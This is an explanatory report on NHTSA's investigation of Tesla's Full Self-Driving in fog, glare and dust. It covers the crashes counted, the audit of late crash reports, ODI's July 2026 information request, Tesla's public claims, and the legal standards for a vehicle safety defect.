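Most of what is public about Tesla's answers comes from NHTSA's later descriptions of them. Tesla gave ODI material on its move to cameras alone, its analyses of individual crashes and an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA wrote that this document appeared particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on vision. The title alone doesn't show whether the document argued for keeping radar, recorded a test or did something else.

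Tesla also often used a measure called "regressions" in its internal papers. In software, a regression is usually something that works worse in a new version than it did in an earlier one. A count of regressions in fog or glare could therefore show whether an update had made FSD worse in those conditions. But ODI couldn't be sure that Tesla used the word this way, and in July 2026 it was still asking for the definition.

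ODI continued to question Tesla through 2025. Tesla claimed confidentiality for its email reply and for parts of its July presentation, so the public cannot tell from either whether the company accepted that there was a problem.

Later that summer ODI raised a related concern about a function that encouraged drivers to use FSD when the car presumed they were drowsy. In an email to Tesla, which NHTSA has released in part, ODI director Topka (2025) objected that such drivers might be unable to supervise the system continuously, as a Level 2 system requires. She asked whether Tesla still stood by its manuals, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive, and if so, how it reconciled them with the new function.

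Topka also cited two public statements that Tesla or its representatives made in August 2025. The first, on 8 August, was that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention". The second, on 10 August, was that an update would arrive within about six weeks and that the trend was towards fewer "nags", the prompts that tell drivers to pay attention. Topka asked Tesla to explain by 30 September whether the statements referred to the drowsiness function. If Tesla answered, its answer doesn't appear to be public. The first statement closely matches a post by Musk that NHTSA later quoted in its July 2026 letter.

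There is a reasonable argument for offering FSD to a drowsy driver who is going to keep driving anyway, because a car that stays in its lane may well be safer than one that drifts out of it. The argument is weakest in poor visibility, when the driver may have to take over from FSD. A drowsy driver takes longer to respond to an alert, and in the crashes ODI examined, the alerts already came too late for drivers who may have been wide awake.

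### The nine crashes

NHTSA's closing document lists nine crashes, with a total of one death and one recorded injury. The original four crashes had the same totals, so none of the five added later is known to have hurt anyone. The table shows what is publicly documented about how each crash entered the case. Its last column refers to AQ25002, NHTSA's separate audit of late crash reports.

| SGO report number | How it entered the case | On the AQ25002 list of late reports? |
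|---|---|---|
| 13781-7181 | One of the four crashes at opening | Yes |
| 13781-7381 | One of the four crashes at opening | No |
| 13781-7767 | One of the four crashes at opening | No |
| 13781-8004 | One of the four crashes at opening | No |
| 13781-7964 | Added by March 2026 | No |
| 13781-8977 | Added by March 2026 | No |
| 13781-9267 | Added by March 2026 | No |
| No number given (two crashes) | Information from Tesla | Not applicable |

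The case documents don't match the Arizona crash to a report number. The number is probably 13781-8004, because report numbers seem to rise with filing date and Tesla reported that crash late. The same pattern suggests that NHTSA already held report 13781-7964 when it opened the case, but hadn't yet recognised that it described a poor-visibility crash.

In the crashes ODI had reviewed, FSD failed to detect the conditions that were impairing its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. ODI didn't say how many crashes fell into each group, which matters for the remedy. If the system never detected the glare, Tesla has to improve the detector, but if it detected the glare and delayed the alert, a lower threshold or a faster alert might be enough.

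ODI found that in each of the additional crashes it discovered through Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Two safeguards therefore failed together. Tracking the vehicle could have let FSD brake on its own, and a timely warning could have let the driver brake instead. Both safeguards depend on the same cameras, so bad images could defeat both at once.

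This finding may not apply to all nine crashes. In the Arizona crash, for example, the Tesla hit a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, and NHTSA hasn't published an account of what FSD detected.

### The update and the three-of-nine estimate

On 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona crash, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. NHTSA evidently saw a connection, since it wrote that its findings included updates Tesla had made "in response to known subject crashes", though the timing could be a coincidence. Tesla hasn't explained it publicly. A responsible manufacturer should improve a system after a fatal crash, and doing so doesn't amount to admitting that the old version was defective, though it does suggest that Tesla's engineers thought the old version could be better.

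Tesla then analysed the nine crashes and estimated that the update "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed at the time. This is the only public estimate of how much the update might help, and Tesla has the most reason to judge the update favourably.

Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash* interprets the estimate as a concession that the update wouldn't have helped in most of the crashes. That is plausible but goes a little further than NHTSA's wording, since Tesla may have lacked the data to tell for some of the other six. Even in the crashes the update "may have affected", it might only have produced an earlier alert that still came too late to prevent the crash.

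Nine crashes are also too few to give a reliable success rate. Even if they were a random sample of the old system's failures, three in nine would be consistent with an update that affects anywhere from about 7% to 70% of such failures (a 95% confidence interval). The estimate covers only the update to the detection system, and Tesla might argue that photon counting or a newer version of FSD would have prevented some of the other six crashes by improving the car's view of the road. NHTSA evidently considered this possible, since in July 2026 it asked Tesla to assess whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash.

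Tesla gave its most direct public response on its April 2026 earnings call, a month after the evaluation closed. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said the company had changed the cameras "some months ago", and Transport Topics reports that the change applied to older vehicles. According to Electrek, Ashok Elluswamy added that recent software makes FSD unavailable if a camera's view isn't clear "because of residue buildup, or what have you".

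Refusing to engage is a stronger safeguard than showing a warning, and it is probably the right one for a dirty camera, because residue builds up slowly and the car can detect it before the driver turns FSD on. But glare over the crest of a hill or a cloud of dust can appear when FSD is already driving at speed. Making FSD unavailable then means handing control to the driver, which again raises the problem of how much warning the driver gets. Elluswamy's "or what have you" may cover those cases, but he didn't explain how.

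ODI concluded that the available data raised concerns and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The analysis covered six additional incidents and more vehicles.

### Why there may be more than nine

Tesla can count a crash for this investigation only if it knows that the crash happened, that FSD was engaged and that visibility was poor. It told ODI that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. ODI believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

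NHTSA didn't describe the labelling problem in detail. Such labels are usually tags, such as "fog" or "sun glare", that staff or software attach to a recording so that engineers can find it later. If Tesla used different tags in different years, or left some recordings untagged, a search for glare crashes would miss some of them.

There may also be a more awkward gap. A search for crashes in which the car recorded poor visibility would miss the most relevant ones, where the system never detected the poor visibility at all. NHTSA's November 2024 definition of a relevant crash mentioned conditions that the vehicle had detected or that consumers had alleged. In July 2026 NHTSA added conditions identified in an assessment after the crash, which should help to close this gap.

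The count of nine crashes is therefore better understood as a minimum than as an estimate. Tesla disclosed this limitation itself, but nobody outside the company can say how many crashes are missing.

### The audit of late reports

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened AQ25002, a separate audit query into Tesla's SGO reports, which ODI had used to build its case. NHTSA wrote in *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) that Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes they described. Most had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. The document lists 123 report numbers, including 13781-7181, one of the four that prompted the visibility case.

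Many of the late reports arrived in a single batch, and others came in gradually. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla had already told NHTSA it had fixed the data collection fault behind the delays, and that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

NHTSA's questions suggest what might have gone wrong. After a crash, a Tesla normally sends data to the company. Software searches the company's databases for crashes that Tesla may have to report, and the company files a report with NHTSA. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated 10 October, NHTSA asked about faults at several points in this process. It had preliminary information that communication modules in some vehicles had affected what data Tesla received. It also understood that certain datasets had not been feeding into the reports, and that Tesla had since begun working through the backlog.

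The sources Tesla gave for its late crash reports included a data privacy request, a verbal report from an employee and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents. These sources suggest that the automated system missed some crashes entirely and that Tesla learned of them only when a person brought them up.

The October letter replaced NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) of 25 September, which was tougher in one respect. In September, NHTSA wrote that it had received allegations of crashes that consumers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla may not have reported to the agency. It demanded a list of every such crash since August 2021 that met the reporting criteria. In October, NHTSA dropped this demand and asked instead how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits, particularly when the car's data doesn't support the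 allegation. It also asked why Tesla hadn't reported a specific crash that killed four people and that Tesla had reportedly blamed on a drunk driver.

NHTSA didn't publicly explain the change. A description of Tesla's process may help the agency find the cause of the delays, but a list would have been a more direct way to find missing crashes. The revised letter did require Tesla to say whether it had finished reviewing its older data, and to identify any sources where its reporting might still be incomplete.

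Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. There was no public sign of a result from the audit by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether Tesla broke the reporting rules or whether its backlog contained further visibility crashes. The audit may also explain why the labelling problem and the late reports look alike to outsiders, although NHTSA hasn't linked the two.

### What outsiders can check

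People without access to Tesla's data can download the SGO records from NHTSA's website, but would struggle to identify the crashes that happened in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* lists the fields. The public version gives the month of the crash, the local time, the city, the type of road and what the car hit. It has a weather category for fog or smoke but none for sun glare or airborne dust, so a manufacturer could accurately report clear weather for a crash in blinding sunshine.

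The narrative would normally make up for this, but Tesla asks NHTSA to keep it confidential. Tesla's argument about competitors is somewhat persuasive for a software version, but it is harder to apply to a statement that the sun was low. The label on a redaction shows that the manufacturer has claimed confidentiality, but NHTSA may not have ruled on the claim.

Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-10653* describes a crash in Las Vegas in April 2025, in which a Tesla with driver assistance engaged hit a passenger car on a highway at 69 mph in clear weather. Glare may have had nothing to do with the crash, but because the narrative is blacked out, the public record isn't enough to rule it out.

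Reporters have tried to recover details redacted from crash records by matching the records to local news. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, matched four fatal crashes from July 2026 to police and press accounts by time, place and circumstances. Tesla filed 236 driver assistance crash reports for that month, its highest monthly total so far. The method works best for fatal crashes, because local newspapers cover them and name the road. It is much less useful for the visibility case, where eight of the nine crashes were not fatal. It also usually can't establish whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot.

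Tesla has been more open about at least one of its robotaxi crashes. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13237* shows an updated report that Tesla filed only to make public its narrative of a November 2025 collision in Austin. According to the narrative, the Tesla was waiting at a red light when a person on a scooter moved into the gap behind it. Equally short narratives for the nine visibility crashes would let outsiders see which involved glare, which involved fog or dust, and what the car hit in each.

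## What the engineering analysis examines

In the preliminary evaluation, ODI worked mostly from crash reports and Tesla's account of them. An engineering analysis is supposed to go further and establish what causes a failure, which vehicles have it and how much danger it creates. ODI can test vehicles, compare them with other manufacturers' products and demand the engineering records behind the design. Its investigators then recommend either closing the case or seeking a recall.

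### Tests, comparisons and a recommendation

NHTSA's web page *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* names the agency's Vehicle Research and Test Center and its Special Crash Investigations programme as two resources that can help with a defect investigation. The programme examines individual crashes in detail.

On a test track, ODI could drive a Tesla towards a dummy car repeatedly in artificial fog or low sun, and record how far away FSD detected the dummy and when the driver got an alert. The nine crashes can't provide comparable data, because they include only cases where things went wrong, and probably nobody measured the fog or glare at the time. The track results would apply only to the software installed that day, though, and Tesla might replace it within weeks. In the document that opened the analysis, NHTSA wrote that ODI would evaluate FSD's performance in degraded conditions,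 but did not say whether it would run its own tests.

NHTSA also sometimes looks at peer vehicles, according to the law firm Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*. A comparison could be useful here because no federal standard specifies how a Level 2 system should behave in fog. If other manufacturers' systems warn drivers earlier in the same conditions, Tesla would struggle to argue that a late warning is unavoidable. But a fair comparison is difficult because several competitors limit their hands-free systems to mapped highways, while FSD works on almost any road. ODI sent its July 2026 letter only to Tesla.

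The investigators' recommendation doesn't itself force a recall. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, the agency would convene a panel to decide whether to force one (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*).

### Whether a recall requires an engineering analysis

The Safety Act doesn't mention preliminary evaluations or engineering analyses, though news stories often call an engineering analysis a "required step" before a recall. Manufacturers can recall vehicles voluntarily without one, and NHTSA conducts one before forcing a recall as a matter of practice. The Act allows the agency to make an initial decision that a defect exists on the basis of testing, inspection, investigation, research "or otherwise". NHTSA must then notify the manufacturer and give it a chance to respond before making a final decision and ordering a recall.

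NHTSA created the two stages to organise its own work. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016), the watchdog for NHTSA's parent, the Department of Transportation, wrote that an investigation typically consists of a preliminary evaluation followed by an engineering analysis "if necessary". Insurance Journal (2023) reports that NHTSA must investigate before it can seek to compel a recall, which does not mean it must complete both stages. But NHTSA would be unwise to order a recall without the evidence an engineering analysis provides, because it might have to defend the order in court.

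A manufacturer must file a recall within five business days after its decision-makers conclude that a safety defect exists, whatever stage NHTSA's investigation has reached. Honigman adds that the manufacturer can't refuse to reach a conclusion once the available information suggests a defect.

Waymo recalled its robotaxis in December 2025 because they might drive past stopped school buses. NHTSA's investigations database lists only a preliminary evaluation before that recall. Waymo had finished installing the software update meant to fix the problem on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents ODI identified happened later. ODI opened a recall query in November 2026 to find out why. An early recall can protect people sooner, but it can also come before anyone fully understands the cause.

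Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* has a misleading headline because ODI can also close the case without a recall. The article's description of an engineering analysis as "the step that typically precedes a recall" is more accurate. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* accurately calls it a key step that could lead to a recall.

### How long it should take

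Insurance Journal reported that in 2023 NHTSA aimed to complete a preliminary evaluation in 120 days and an engineering analysis in one year. The agency's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* page gives a newer target of eight months for a preliminary evaluation. The FSD preliminary evaluation took 517 days, more than four times the older target and about twice the newer one.

That isn't unusual for ODI. The inspector general examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that only one had met its target, according to ProgramBusiness' *NHTSA Failed to Complete Defect Probes in Timely Manner, Government Audit Finds*. Preliminary evaluations in the sample stayed open for an average of 617 days, somewhat longer than the FSD evaluation. ODI's staff and managers blamed their workload for the delays.

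ODI's current staffing for this work is unclear. An older DOT Office of Inspector General document lists 20 staff in the investigation phase, 13 who looked for potential problems beforehand and 8 who managed recalls. Case numbers in NHTSA's database suggest that from the start of 2026 to 19 November, ODI opened nine preliminary evaluations, seven engineering analyses, six recall queries and 14 petition reviews. It also had cases from earlier years.

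The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) made 12 recommendations. NHTSA disagreed with one and proposed an alternative, and it had yet to implement any of the 12 when the audit came out. The auditors also credited ODI with progress, including a restructured office and better data systems, in a passage quoted in the Center for Auto Safety's *Department of Transportation Inspector General Audit of NHTSA Office of Defects Investigation*.

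Delay is a particular problem with software, because most drivers may be using a new version by the time ODI understands the old one. The auditors warned that slow investigations limit NHTSA's ability to respond to rapidly evolving risks. FSD changes much faster than a brake or an air bag, and the July letter alone refers to version 13.2.1, from December 2024, and version 14.2.1.

ODI will probably miss its one-year target for finishing the engineering analysis, which falls on 18 March 2027. It took 106 days to send Tesla its questions, and the last answers weren't due until day 189, more than halfway through the one-year period. The Autopilot engineering analysis took about 22 months.

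### What changed on 18 March 2026

The estimate rose by 793,752 vehicles, or about a third, to 3,203,754 because newer model years were added. The increase does not show that the problem has become more common.

The case still rests on only nine counted crashes and no owner complaints, according to NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). By comparison, ODI had 701 complaints when it opened an engineering analysis in November 2026 into Honda and Acura engines that allegedly fail to restart after stopping automatically. There is no minimum number, according to an archived NHTSA page, *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*. Owners can easily recognise an engine that won't restart, but a driver who crashes in glare may not know that the car should have given a warning.

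Marquette reported two injuries and one death, but NHTSA's table lists two "injury incidents", one person injured and one killed. The fatal crash is probably one of the two incidents.

ODI also said that it would analyse six recent incidents that might be related. It hasn't publicly added them to its count, which was still nine crashes in the July letter. Five of the six report numbers are close to or above the number of Tesla's report on a November 2025 crash in Austin, so these five incidents probably date from around the end of 2025 or early 2026. Tesla began developing its update to the degradation detection system in June 2024, so the cars involved are more likely to have had the update than those in the earlier crashes. These incidents may therefore give ODI its best chance to see how the updated system performs on the road.

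The update matters because NHTSA wrote in the opening document that the available data raised concerns about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". The document that closed the preliminary evaluation on the same day doesn't include this phrase. If ODI had questioned only the original system, Tesla could have answered that it had already fixed the problem.

The evidence for a concern about the updated system seemed weak at that point because ODI didn't yet know which cars had the update. ODI may have been relying largely on Tesla's three-of-nine estimate, which is a reason to investigate the updated system but not an observed failure of it.

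### The letter of 2 July 2026

The table groups the 24 items in ODI's information request by subject and shows when each answer was due after ODI granted Tesla an extension in August.

| Subject | Items due 12 August | Items due 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet and mileage | 1, 2 | None |
| What the sensors can detect | 6, 7, 8 | 3 |
| Crashes | None | 9 |
| Internal tests, documents and design changes | None | 4, 5, 10, 11 |
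| The software that detects poor visibility | 15, 17 | 16 |
| Alerts and driver engagement | 14, 20, 21, 22, 23 | 13 |
| Public claims and drivers' understanding | 12, 18, 19 | None |
| Misuse | 24 | None |

ODI repeated its 2024 request for a list of cars that have ever had FSD activated, and also asked which of them had an active FSD subscription on 1 June 2026. It could use the list to check whether crashes are concentrated among cars with older cameras and computers, and to identify which cars could receive a remedy.

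Tesla must also bring its monthly mileage figures up to date from July 2024. ODI could use them to calculate poor-visibility crashes per million miles of FSD use, which outsiders can't do. But NHTSA didn't ask for miles driven in fog, glare or dust. If many drivers turn FSD off when fog appears, a low crash rate over all FSD miles could hide a high one in fog.

For each sensor, Tesla must state the maximum distances at which the sensor can detect an object and classify it (identify what it is) in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla must also report how accurately the sensor measures another vehicle's relative speed. If Tesla lacks these figures, it must supply comparable tests or explain in detail how it expects performance to differ from ideal conditions.

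These distances would be among the most useful numbers in the case. A car at 65 mph needs about 60 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard immediately. If Tesla's cameras could detect a stopped car in glare only from 50 metres away, FSD couldn't brake in time at that speed, however good the rest of its software was. It would have to slow down or hand over to the driver before the cameras detected anything.

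The questions cover every object-detection method Tesla used from 2020 to 2026, including radar, in the last cars that drove with it, and the camera-only system that replaced it. ODI could compare the two on the same measures. Item 3, which has the later deadline, covers photon counting.

ODI also asks Tesla to sort poor-visibility conditions into those in which FSD keeps driving, those in which it disengages and those it can't recognise. If the last category includes ordinary sun glare, Tesla will have confirmed much of what ODI alleges, but if it is empty, Tesla will have to explain why the system gave no warning in some of the crashes.

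ODI again asked Tesla for the speed at impact and the timing of alerts in every relevant crash, including any beyond the nine. Tesla must now also say whether each car had the Vision Failsafe Ranker and photon counting.

ODI asked for video and data logs, along with recreations of what the driver's screen would have shown and of the path FSD intended to take. Investigators could compare these. If the video shows a faint car ahead but the screen and the planned path show an empty road, FSD failed to detect the car, and the display gave the driver no indication of this. If the car appears on the screen but the planned path goes through it, the failure lies elsewhere in the software.

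ODI now asks about these crashes only if FSD was engaged at some point in the preceding 15 seconds, down from 30 in 2024. A crash 20 seconds after the driver took over no longer counts, which seems reasonable, since a car at 65 mph covers more than 400 metres in 15 seconds.

The definition of reduced visibility is ambiguous about glare. It covers conditions that the car "cannot clear", and NHTSA notes that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into a camera. Tesla could therefore try to leave out crashes in which its cameras should have been able to compensate. This probably wouldn't succeed, because the agency names glare as a subject of the investigation several times in the same letter.

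### Training data and error counts

For each version of the software that detects poor visibility, ODI asked what the training data contained and when Tesla expanded or changed it. If Tesla added dust images only after a crash in dust, for example, the earlier version may have had little chance of recognising dust.

The error counts that ODI requested could be misleading if Tesla gives only overall totals. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 poor-visibility images, 900 show fog, 80 show glare and 20 show dust. If the software detects 855 of the fog images, 40 of the glare images and 5 of the dust images, it detects 90% overall but misses half the glare and three-quarters of the dust. ODI asked how many examples of each condition the datasets contain but didn't explicitly ask for separate error counts, so it may need to request them.

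NHTSA asked Tesla for ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers a warning. Random selection makes it harder for Tesla to send only its clearest pictures. Ten images can't reveal much about a large dataset, but they could show whether Tesla's "glare" label covers a low sun that nearly hides the road or just a bright sky.

Tesla must also describe the logic the software uses to act on these classifications. A classifier could recognise fog correctly, but the alert could still come too late if the software waits for several bad images in a row before issuing it.

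### "Radar Saves Us" and Tesla's internal records

In the July letter, NHTSA connected "Radar Saves Us", the internal document Tesla handed over during the preliminary evaluation, to the conditions in the nine crashes and to changes in the degradation detection system.

Electrek reports that the title hadn't appeared in public before the July letter. NHTSA printed it in square brackets, which under its rules mark information a company wants kept confidential, so Tesla may have claimed confidentiality even for the title. The contents haven't been published.

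Besides the document itself, ODI requires Tesla to hand over emails, meeting notes, chat messages and engineering tickets that discuss why Tesla staff produced the document or how they reviewed it. Tesla must also supply the supporting reports and test records, identify the source of any data and explain how the document relates to design changes. ODI could then establish who wrote the document and when, what evidence they had and whether Tesla acted on it.

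Under the Safety Act, whether a limitation is a safety defect doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer knew about it. Electrek argues otherwise, saying that evidence of Tesla knowing about a safety gap would be the difference between a design choice and a defect. Tesla's knowledge matters more for timing, because it affects when the company should have decided whether to recall its cars. Evidence of what Tesla knew could also show that its engineers thought a risk was serious or had found a practical way to reduce it.

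In the letter, ODI also asked for tests of FSD in poor visibility from before and after the move to cameras alone in 2021, and for any comparisons between versions. Tesla must say what prompted each study, such as a crash, an internal concern or an instruction from management. Tesla's answer about the June 2024 update should show whether the company began it in response to the Arizona crash.

ODI also asked for each document's creation date, authors and modification history. These details would help investigators distinguish what Tesla's engineers wrote at the time from explanations the company prepared after the investigation began.

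### Alerts and the driver's attention

ODI wants to know what a driver sees, hears or feels when visibility worsens. For each alert, Tesla must give the trigger, colour, text size, loudness, duration and position, and say whether the driver can dismiss it. It must also supply any human factors research (studies of how people perceive and respond to a design) behind the alert, including any for the 2024 redesign that removed a chime.

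Several items concern what the driver is doing before an alert. NHTSA asked Tesla to identify every acceptable hand position and activity while using FSD. The answer affects how much warning a driver needs, because someone whose hands are already on the wheel can steer sooner than someone holding a cup of coffee.

Tesla must provide its research on how quickly drivers intervene, including how it recruited the people it tested. If it tested mostly its own employees or experienced FSD users, they might have reacted faster than ordinary owners. Drivers could also react more slowly in fog than in a clear-weather test, because they have to work out what is ahead as well as take control.

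ODI also asked how FSD keeps drivers engaged when the driver monitoring system isn't prompting them to pay attention. A monitoring system may detect that a driver is facing the road, but not whether the driver knows the cameras can no longer see it. The display could help the driver realize this by showing FSD's confidence falling before the system reaches its limit.

### The 15 public claims

ODI listed 15 statements for Tesla to assess: one from its website, ten from its X account and four from Elon Musk's. For each, Tesla must say whether the statement matches what FSD was designed to do and what it has done in testing or use. Tesla must also say whether the statement implies more capability than FSD has, and whether the company has corrected or clarified it or plans to.

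Four of the statements are about where or when FSD works. Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", in reply to a video a driver had filmed from inside the cabin in poor visibility. Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post claiming it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In the other two posts, Tesla said FSD wasn't limited to "specific conditions" and that it worked anywhere it was available, "not just on one highway at noon in July in perfect conditions".

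These claims are hard to reconcile with Tesla's manuals, which list fog and direct sun as limitations. Tesla could say that "can drive" doesn't mean "can drive equally well", and that it tells drivers to stay alert by calling the system "Supervised". ODI can check that defence against Tesla's figures for detection distances in fog and glare.

Five statements concern how much attention drivers need to pay. When a user asked about texting while using FSD version 14.2.1, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also called a video of a driver making espresso "so cool". In it, the driver leaned back out of reach of the steering wheel and said he could even take a nap. Tesla posted a video of drivers dancing and using coffee makers, and argued in another post that a computer must make all driving decisions because it never gets sleepy. The fifth statement is Musk's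 August 2025 post about reducing the need for driver attention.

Tesla could tell ODI that texting isn't an acceptable activity, but that would contradict its chief executive. If it says texting is acceptable, it will have to explain how someone looking at a phone would notice a silent message about a blinded camera.

Three more statements describe the car as driving itself: the website's "Drives for You", the post about "autonomous transport" and one saying that a $99 monthly subscription turns a Tesla into a personal robotaxi under the owner's supervision. The remaining three are about safety and unfamiliar situations. In one, Tesla wrote that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes (about 206 million miles a day), and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". That figure includes miles driven without FSD, and collecting a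 lot of data doesn't guarantee that the software has learned to handle every rare event in it.

Thirteen of the 14 posts in NHTSA's letter appeared after ODI opened the investigation in October 2024, based on the posting time that X includes in each post's identification number. On 29 March 2026, 11 days after ODI upgraded the case, Tesla posted that FSD wasn't limited to specific conditions. ODI had already asked the company in May 2024 to make its public messages consistent with its instructions to drivers.

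The 13 later posts came after the four original crashes, so they can't have influenced those drivers, and there is no public evidence that any driver in the other five crashes saw them. These posts are more relevant to what drivers expect of FSD now. ODI separately asked Tesla for its assessment of how well owners understand FSD's limits in poor visibility, and for the research behind it. A survey showing that most owners knew about the glare problem would help Tesla considerably more than a footnote on its website.

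### Foreseeable misuse

The final item requires Tesla to list every form of misuse or abuse it considered while developing FSD, and what it did to discourage each one. Tesla presumably considered drivers who look at their phones, fall asleep or try to defeat the monitoring system. ODI could then check whether the safeguards still work when the cameras lose their view. Allowing a distracted driver several seconds to look up may be adequate on a clear road but not in a dust cloud.

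An incomplete list would also be informative. If Tesla never considered that drivers who had used FSD successfully in light fog might try it in thick fog, it may not have designed a safeguard for them. If it did consider this, ODI can ask why it chose a warning rather than, say, a lower speed. The public claims are also relevant, because it is harder to blame drivers for misuse that the company or its chief executive has appeared to encourage.

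### Tesla's reply and the status of the case

Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer. If it doesn't answer fully and on time, NHTSA can seek civil penalties and ask a court to order compliance. At $27,874 a day per violation, penalties would take almost 14 years to reach the maximum of $139,356,994 for a single violation, or about 208 days if the agency treated all 24 items as separate violations. The maximum is about half of Tesla's average daily revenue in 2024, so a court order or the prospect of a longer investigation may be a stronger incentive.

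On 5 August, the letter's deadline for requesting an extension, Tesla asked for six more weeks for eight items. ODI agreed the next day. According to NHTSA's memo, Tesla said it needed the time to find and compile documents. The extension covers much of the most important evidence, including the internal tests and the material on "Radar Saves Us". Under the letter's terms, Tesla still had to provide by 12 August whatever it had ready.

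The extension alone doesn't suggest that Tesla was obstructing the investigation. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE24031-01* (2024) records that ODI had granted Tesla a partial extension during the preliminary evaluation. In the separate case about traffic violations, Tesla got more time in January 2026 after citing the holidays and other requests it was answering at the same time, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) shows that ODI granted another partial extension in that case in March.

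By early December 2026, more than ten weeks after the extended deadline, there was no public copy of a reply from Tesla and no sign that ODI had closed the case. Tesla may nonetheless have replied. The inspector general found in 2023 that NHTSA was slow to post investigation documents on its website, as the Center for Auto Safety notes, and Tesla has claimed confidentiality for much of what it has already given ODI.

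## What NHTSA would have to show to find a defect

NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect. ODI had only described what happened in the crashes it reviewed when Electrek wrote in March 2026 that the agency had "found" that the degradation detection system fails to warn drivers. If Tesla refused a recall and the dispute went to court, the government would have to prove that a defect exists and that it relates to motor vehicle safety.

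### The legal definitions

Under 49 U.S.C. § 30102, a "defect" includes any defect in the performance, construction, components or materials of a vehicle or its equipment. "Motor vehicle safety" means performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents and of death or injury in them.

The first definition is circular, but the word "performance" helps NHTSA because a part can match its design exactly and still perform badly enough to be defective.

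Most of the detail on what NHTSA must show comes from several recall disputes between the government and General Motors (GM), which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided in the 1970s and 1980s. In a recall dispute, the trial judge hears the evidence afresh instead of deferring to NHTSA, and the government must show that its case is more likely right than wrong.

### Wheels: how many failures, and whose fault

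In the early 1960s GM sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with an optional three-piece wheel, and some of the wheels broke. The government submitted sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failures. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks, often with large campers, and argued that only failures within the specified load limits should count. The trial judge instead ruled that a large number of failures proves a defect, whatever caused them.

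In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called *Wheels*, the D.C. Circuit rejected both positions and held that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which the court called ordinary abuse, but excludes gross abuse, such as loading a truck to four times its limit.

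A "significant" number of failures only has to be "non-de minimis", meaning more than trivial, and it will usually be a small share of the parts sold. The court said relevant factors include the failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safe driving. The government doesn't have to explain why the part fails. For a part that should last as long as the vehicle, it only has to show a significant number of failures, and the manufacturer must then prove that gross abuse caused them. Some owners had described very heavy loads, so the judges sent the case back to give GM a chance to prove gross abuse.

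Tesla's position that drivers must supervise FSD at all times resembles GM's argument about load limits. GM's lawyer conceded that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", and everybody also knows that drivers sometimes look away from the road. A driver who glances at a phone for two seconds is probably committing ordinary abuse, while one who defeats the monitoring system and goes to sleep is much closer to gross abuse.

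What a manufacturer tells its customers also affects which misuse it should foresee. A plate on each GM truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds. A Chevrolet brochure showed one of the pickups carrying a camper and towing a boat. Tesla's post about driving in "whiteout conditions" could encourage drivers to use FSD in poor visibility, and NHTSA could use such posts in court much as the government used the plate and the brochure.

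GM had also written to owners in 1969 to warn them about overloading. The D.C. Circuit held that the letters were no defence, partly because GM never acknowledged in them that the wheels had a defect. Tesla's manuals have a similar weakness, because drivers who read that a message will appear when a camera is blinded have a reason to wait for it.

### Pitman Arms: how much risk is unreasonable

A pitman arm is a steering part that transfers the motion of the steering wheel to the rods that move the front wheels. In 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs, it could snap, causing the driver to lose control of the steering. GM sold 26,424 replacement arms for those two model years, about six times as many as for the two years before or the two after.

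By the time of the appeal, GM no longer disputed that the arms were defective. It argued that they almost always broke during parking and slow turns, where losing steering wasn't dangerous. Its expert predicted one incapacitating injury and one lesser injury over the remaining life of the cars. The trial judge had sided with GM, noting that the cars had covered about 24 billion miles without a documented injury or death from a broken arm.

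The D.C. Circuit reversed him in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*. The majority's opinion, only a few sentences long, relies on three undisputed facts: GM had sold far more replacement arms than normal, arms had failed while people were driving, and a failure made the driver lose control. The majority held that these facts alone showed an unreasonable risk of accidents.

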